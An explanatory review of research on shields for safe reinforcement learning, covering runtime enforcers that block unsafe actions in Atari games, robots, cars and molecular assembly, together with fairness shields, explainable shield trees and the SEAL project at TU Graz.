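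At the other extreme, the Atari study used the game itself as the model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for 31 games (the paper also gives the number as 30). Some are easy to satisfy, such as not overheating the gun in *Assault*, while others need near-perfect play, such as always scoring a strike in *Bowling*. The team checked seven sets of agents, trained with five leading algorithms, from 30 starting positions per game. They found 24 properties that every agent violated and only four that every agent satisfied.

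Their shield needs no simplified model. Before each move, it runs the game emulator a few steps ahead, and if the agent's preferred action leads to a violation, it rewinds and tries others. With a five-step look-ahead, it prevented every violation of the properties that depend only on very recent actions. But for one type of agent, 26 of the 43 properties stayed at 0% safe with or without the shield, and for another type 21 did. In *Bowling*, for example, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses every pin. Looking that far ahead is infeasible, because with 18 possible actions even five steps can require checking 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, sequences. The emulator modeled the game perfectly, so the shield failed here only because its look-ahead was too short.

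Giacobbe and colleagues added the shield after training, so their study provides no evidence about learning speed. The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average. The researchers suggest that ordinary training leaves the violations in place because an agent that learns from its score has little to gain by removing them.

### Molecules, robots and cars

One of the group's papers, *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving* (Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2026), applies RL to a physical task, in simulation and without a shield. A scanning tunnelling microscope can push single molecules across a surface with a very fine tip, but human experts may need months to arrange about a hundred atoms. In the paper's method, a program first assigns each molecule to a target, and a logic solver looks for an order of moves in which every molecule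 has an empty corridor to travel through. If no such order exists, the program changes the assignment and tries again. RL agents then push the molecules along their corridors.

The solver guarantees that the corridor is free, but nothing blocks a tip movement that would push the molecule out of it. The agents only earn more reward for staying inside, so this part of the system is reward shaping. They kept to the corridor 97.3% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the type of molecule. Across 165 assembly runs with more than 30,000 molecules, Pranger and colleagues counted 10 collisions, about one for every 3,000 molecules. That is impressive for a method with no guarantee at the last step. A shield could have covered that step, but it would probably have had to be probabilistic, because molecules respond to the tip partly at random. The team says its next task is to close the gap between the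 simulator and a real microscope, which includes working out how to detect and recover from changes in the tip.

Researchers first applied shielding to computer games and have only recently turned to robots and autonomous cars. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which Könighofer co-wrote, describes the work on robots and cars as "first steps" towards real-world use. According to her staff page at Graz University of Technology, her goal is for engineers to use shields to certify their systems, in applications as demanding as urban driving and intelligent medical devices.

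## The problems named in 2022 and the work done on them since

Könighofer and colleagues end the 2022 chapter with the obstacles to wider use: formal methods need a model that is often missing, environments are partly hidden, and published results are hard to compare. Earlier in the chapter, they also say that computing a shield in advance can take too long. Researchers have since made progress on hidden environments and on software, but much less on getting a model that engineers can trust. The 2025 review, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still lists getting such a model first among its open questions.

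### Models, and what counts as danger

Most AI methods avoid models so that the system is free to learn the task in its own way, whereas most formal methods require them. Large systems are hard to model, and a simplified model can make an enforcer too cautious or, in complex applications, wrong. The chapter therefore calls for ways to generate models automatically.

Such a method now exists for one family of environments, the small grid worlds in MiniGrid, a popular library for RL research. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents MiniGridSafe, an extension that generates a formal model of any of these grids with a single command. A companion library, tempestpy, computes a shield from the model and connects it to standard learning software. Previously, users had to write the model by hand in a specialist language and build the shield's lookup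 table into their own code.

The translation works because a MiniGridSafe world is already a program with exact rules, unlike a street or a hospital ward. For other environments, tempestpy users still have to supply the model and a function that converts each observation into one of the model's states. If that function assigns a drone to the wrong cell, the shield looks up the wrong list of safe actions.

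Data can fill some of the gaps, as in *ProSh* and the work of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

The chapter also points out that some dangers are hard to define mathematically, such as those posed by a robot that has to touch a person. The rule "never touch anyone" would stop a care robot from helping a patient out of bed. A limit on force is more sensible, but a force that is harmless to a forearm could injure an eye. Automatic translation and learned probabilities don't help, because both start from states that a designer has already labelled unsafe.

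### The cost of computing a shield

Each additional moving object multiplies the number of states that a shield computed in advance has to cover. On a 20-by-20 grid, one drone has 400 possible positions, two drones have 160,000 combinations and three have 64 million. According to the chapter, this can lead to long computing times and huge databases. If the environment changes or is partly unknown, computing everything beforehand is impossible.

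Online shielding, which Könighofer and four colleagues proposed in 2021, calculates risks while the agent is moving, so it doesn't have to analyze situations that never come up. It suits agents that only occasionally have a decision to make, such as a service robot that can choose a direction only at the end of a corridor. As the robot travels down the corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of what could happen over the next few steps, covering every place the other moving agents might have reached by then. It computes the risk of each direction and blocks the risky ones when the robot arrives.

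The researchers tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake can turn only at crossings and must not hit its opponent. They timed 200 computations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest computation took about three. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds, because the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Computing a shield in advance for a comparable map had taken about six hours, even though it looked only ten steps ahead.

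With a 15-step shield, the learner won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 without one. The baseline was weak, though, because the learner's only input was the distance to the next apple. Without a shield, it had no way of avoiding the other snake.

Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that online shielding cannot guarantee an answer in time, because the size of the small MDP depends on how many crossings and other agents are nearby. If the robot reaches the junction before the shield has finished, it has to wait. Waiting does no harm in a corridor, but a car at motorway speed cannot pause. It would need a fallback manoeuvre already shown to be safe, so engineers would have to do some of the analysis in advance.

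The size limit also affects the newest software. Pranger and Könighofer reported in June 2026 that their tool works only for small state spaces, because it stores each state of the model separately. They plan to switch to symbolic model checking, in which one compact expression can represent a large set of states. According to the 2025 review, the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. Both can be true because an environment can be far larger than the model used to compute its shield. Jansen and colleagues, for example, analysed one adversary at a time and combined the results during the game.

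### Hidden and unknown environments

The shields described so far work only if the environment's current state is known. A car's sensors cannot detect what is behind a parked lorry, and according to the chapter, information in such settings may be incorrect as well as incomplete.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), Carr, Jansen and colleagues handle incomplete information by tracking every state the agent might be in. Their program updates this set after each action and observation, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. For example, if a robot could be in either of two cells and one has a hole to the east, the shield blocks "east" until an observation rules that cell out.

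The method requires a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. For a rule such as "never enter a hole", this list can include transitions that never happen. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the list has to be exact, since the shield might otherwise rely on a route that does not exist.

The team tested the shields on six grid tasks, including refuelling a rover and evading a faster robot. The table gives the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six tasks, with at most one violation per episode.

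| Training condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the rule in 63% of its training episodes. The shield also sped up learning in most tasks, but made little difference in the evasion task, where the actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision.

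The last row of the table suggests that an agent can learn most of what a shield enforces. But in most experiments in a later Snake study with deep Q-learning, Könighofer's group found that agents trained behind a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than agents trained without one, even when they had received a penalty for every blocked action. The difference may come from how the shield is removed, since phasing it out gradually lets the agent make a few mistakes while it can still learn from them.

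Tracking the states an agent might be in takes a lot of computation. An environment with 37 states, the size of the smallest maze in the follow-up study, has about 137 billion non-empty sets of states, and any of them could in principle be the set of states the agent might be in. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and compute a small shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that every dangerous crossing is checked. The agent may take only actions that all the small shields allow, and the researchers prove that this keeps it out of every forbidden state.

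In a maze of 101 states, dividing the work cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. The method also finished several tasks on which the undivided method ran out of time. According to the abstract, it can handle environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier methods could, but the state counts in the results support a smaller gain. In the pursuit task, for example, the largest environment solved grew from 9,690 states to 49,235, a factor of about five. Someone also has to choose how to divide the environment, which is easy for a grid but less obvious for city traffic.

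Neither study deals with incorrect information. If a faulty sensor gives a reading that the model rules out at the robot's true position, the program removes that position from its list, and the shield no longer protects the robot from the dangers there. Wholly unknown environments also remain an open problem. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a conference tutorial given in May 2026 by Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, lists among its research questions whether any guarantee is possible when the dynamics are truly unknown.

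### Comparing one enforcer with another

In 2022 the formal-methods community had only begun to develop a standard set of test problems. Könighofer and colleagues explain that research groups work on different applications and use different mathematics, which makes it hard to compare, for instance, a method based on reachability with one based on barrier functions. AI researchers had built test environments such as OpenAI's Safety Gym, but these did not reflect the requirements of runtime enforcement.

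Another problem was that the usual measures don't show how many harmless actions an enforcer blocks. Some over-blocking is unavoidable when the AI system is a black box, but researchers in runtime verification usually report how much a monitor slows a system down and how rich its rule language is. Counting violations doesn't reveal over-blocking either, because a shield that never lets a drone take off would record no violations. Reward is a better indicator, but the car-platoon experiment showed that it also depends on how often the simulator produces the danger in question.

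MiniGridSafe provides some of the shared test problems. Its grids can include slippery tiles, controls that sometimes repeat an action, and other actors that patrol, wander or give chase. Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate it on two grids, averaging five training runs for each setting. In the first, the agent has to pass a lava field on slippery tiles. Shields with risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001 kept violations low and led to high reward early in training, while the unshielded agent learned a reasonable route but kept falling into the lava. In the second, a shielded agent quickly reached the goal, whereas an unshielded one never learned to avoid an adversary.

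These results compare reward and violations with and without a shield. They do not compare the shield with another enforcer or measure over-caution. Researchers could measure over-caution with tempestpy, which computes the risk of every action in every state. They could run another enforcer on the same grid and count how many actions within the risk limit it blocks.

Goodall and colleagues have released a similar open-source library, MASA-Safe-RL, for building experiments from interchangeable parts, and their tutorial uses it on a miniature PAC-MAN. Both libraries make experiments easier to repeat, but they aren't yet a common benchmark, which would require competing groups to report the same measures on the same tasks. Grid worlds are also a poor test of methods designed for smooth motion. Pranger and Könighofer plan automatic translations for Isaac Lab, a robotics library that would provide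 a more demanding test.

### Explaining what a shield blocks

Könighofer's group has since worked toward goals that were not among the chapter's open problems for enforcers. One is to explain a shield's decisions. A shield is usually a large lookup table that records which actions are forbidden but not why.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, including Könighofer, 2026) replaces the table with three levels of trees. For example, an operator might ask why a car 4 metres behind an obstacle isn't allowed to keep its speed.

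1. A decision tree classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. Here it is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres.
2. Another decision tree gives the permitted actions. Below 5 metres, the car may only brake.
3. An execution tree shows what could happen after the forbidden action. If the car keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres away at the next step, and even braking will then be too late.

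When outcomes depend on chance, the third tree collects the most probable paths to an unsafe state until their combined probability exceeds the risk limit. In one frozen-lake example with a limit of 0.075, the paths' probabilities add up to 0.08.

The researchers measured a shield by the size of its lookup table and a tree by its number of nodes. The table below covers four motorway tasks and two in which an aircraft taxis along a centreline. For tasks with several second-level trees, the figure is an average.

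| Task | Shield | Whole shield as one tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Splitting the tree into levels helps most in the hardest motorway task, where an operator would read two trees, one with 57 nodes and one with about 45, instead of a single tree with 555. Splitting makes almost no difference in the fixed-speed tasks.

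Small trees may still be hard to understand, and Rieder and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work. The trees are also small partly because people supply some of the concepts, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The trees explain why the shield forbids an action, but not why the agent chose one of the permitted actions.

### Fairness over a run of decisions

In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger, Könighofer and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to decisions about people. For each applicant in turn, the shield receives the applicant's group, a classifier's recommendation to accept or reject, and the penalty for overruling it, then makes the final decision. One rule it can enforce is demographic parity, which limits the difference between two groups' acceptance rates.

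Suppose the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most 0.1 over 100 applicants. After 99 decisions, 25 of 49 applicants from group A and 20 of 50 from group B have been accepted. If the last applicant is from A, the shield has to reject them, which brings the rates to 0.50 and 0.40. If the applicant is from B, it has to accept them, which brings the rates to about 0.51 and 0.41. The classifier's output makes no difference in either case. The difference between the groups is then within the limit, but the last applicant may reasonably feel unfairly treated.

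To avoid expensive corrections late in the sequence, the shield plans backwards from the end. Let V be the lowest expected cost of finishing within the limit. After the last decision, V is zero if the difference is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that,

V = Σ θ(x) · min{V_keep(x), V_overrule(x) + c(x)}

where x is a possible next applicant together with the classifier's recommendation, θ(x) is its probability and c(x) is the cost of overruling. V depends only on the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, so the program doesn't have to consider every possible history separately.

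The shield guarantees that every run ends within the fairness limit, whereas most earlier methods guarantee fairness only on average or in the long run. The guarantee holds even if the estimated probabilities are wrong, because acceptance rates depend on decisions that the shield makes itself, although it may then overrule the classifier more often than necessary. A drone's safety also depends on the wind, so a drone's shield can lose its guarantee if its model is wrong.

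The classifiers never exceeded the limits with shields, but without them they did so in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified applicants only. Computing a shield took about 1 second and 30 megabytes for 100 decisions under demographic parity, and 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes for 75 decisions under equal opportunity. Cano and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases, but some classifiers lost close to 60 percentage points under equal opportunity with a limit of 0.1, which would make them useless in practice.

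The guarantee is weaker when an organisation has to pass repeated checks on its whole record. Suppose one person from group A and 99 from group B apply in the first year, and all are rejected. In the second year 99 from A and one from B apply, and all are accepted. The groups' acceptance rates are equal within each year, but over both years A's is 99% and B's is 1%. A shield that recomputes its plan each period using the past record met the fairness limit in every test run. Its proof requires enough applicants from both groups, and in the equal-opportunity tests that was true only about half the time.

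### The SEAL project

The Austrian Science Fund gave Könighofer an ASTRA award of €1 million over five years for her next project, SEAL. Her university, TU Graz (2026), announced in June that SEAL will extend her work on shields to ethics, fairness and explainability. It says this work has so far focused on safety properties such as collision avoidance. TU Graz's *FWF ASTRA Award for Bettina Könighofer* (2026) also lists compliance with legal rules among the project's aims.

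In the June announcement, Könighofer said that her group examines individual aspects that matter and uses symbolic AI to make sure that the system keeps to defined rules. The group does not try to understand a neural network's decision making as a whole, which she called "an extraordinarily difficult challenge". This sensibly avoids a problem that nobody has solved, but it only works for rules that someone can define. Demographic parity is a formula, so a shield can enforce it. Many ethical rules are harder to define, as in the case of the robot that has to touch a patient, where the difficulty is specifying what it must not do.
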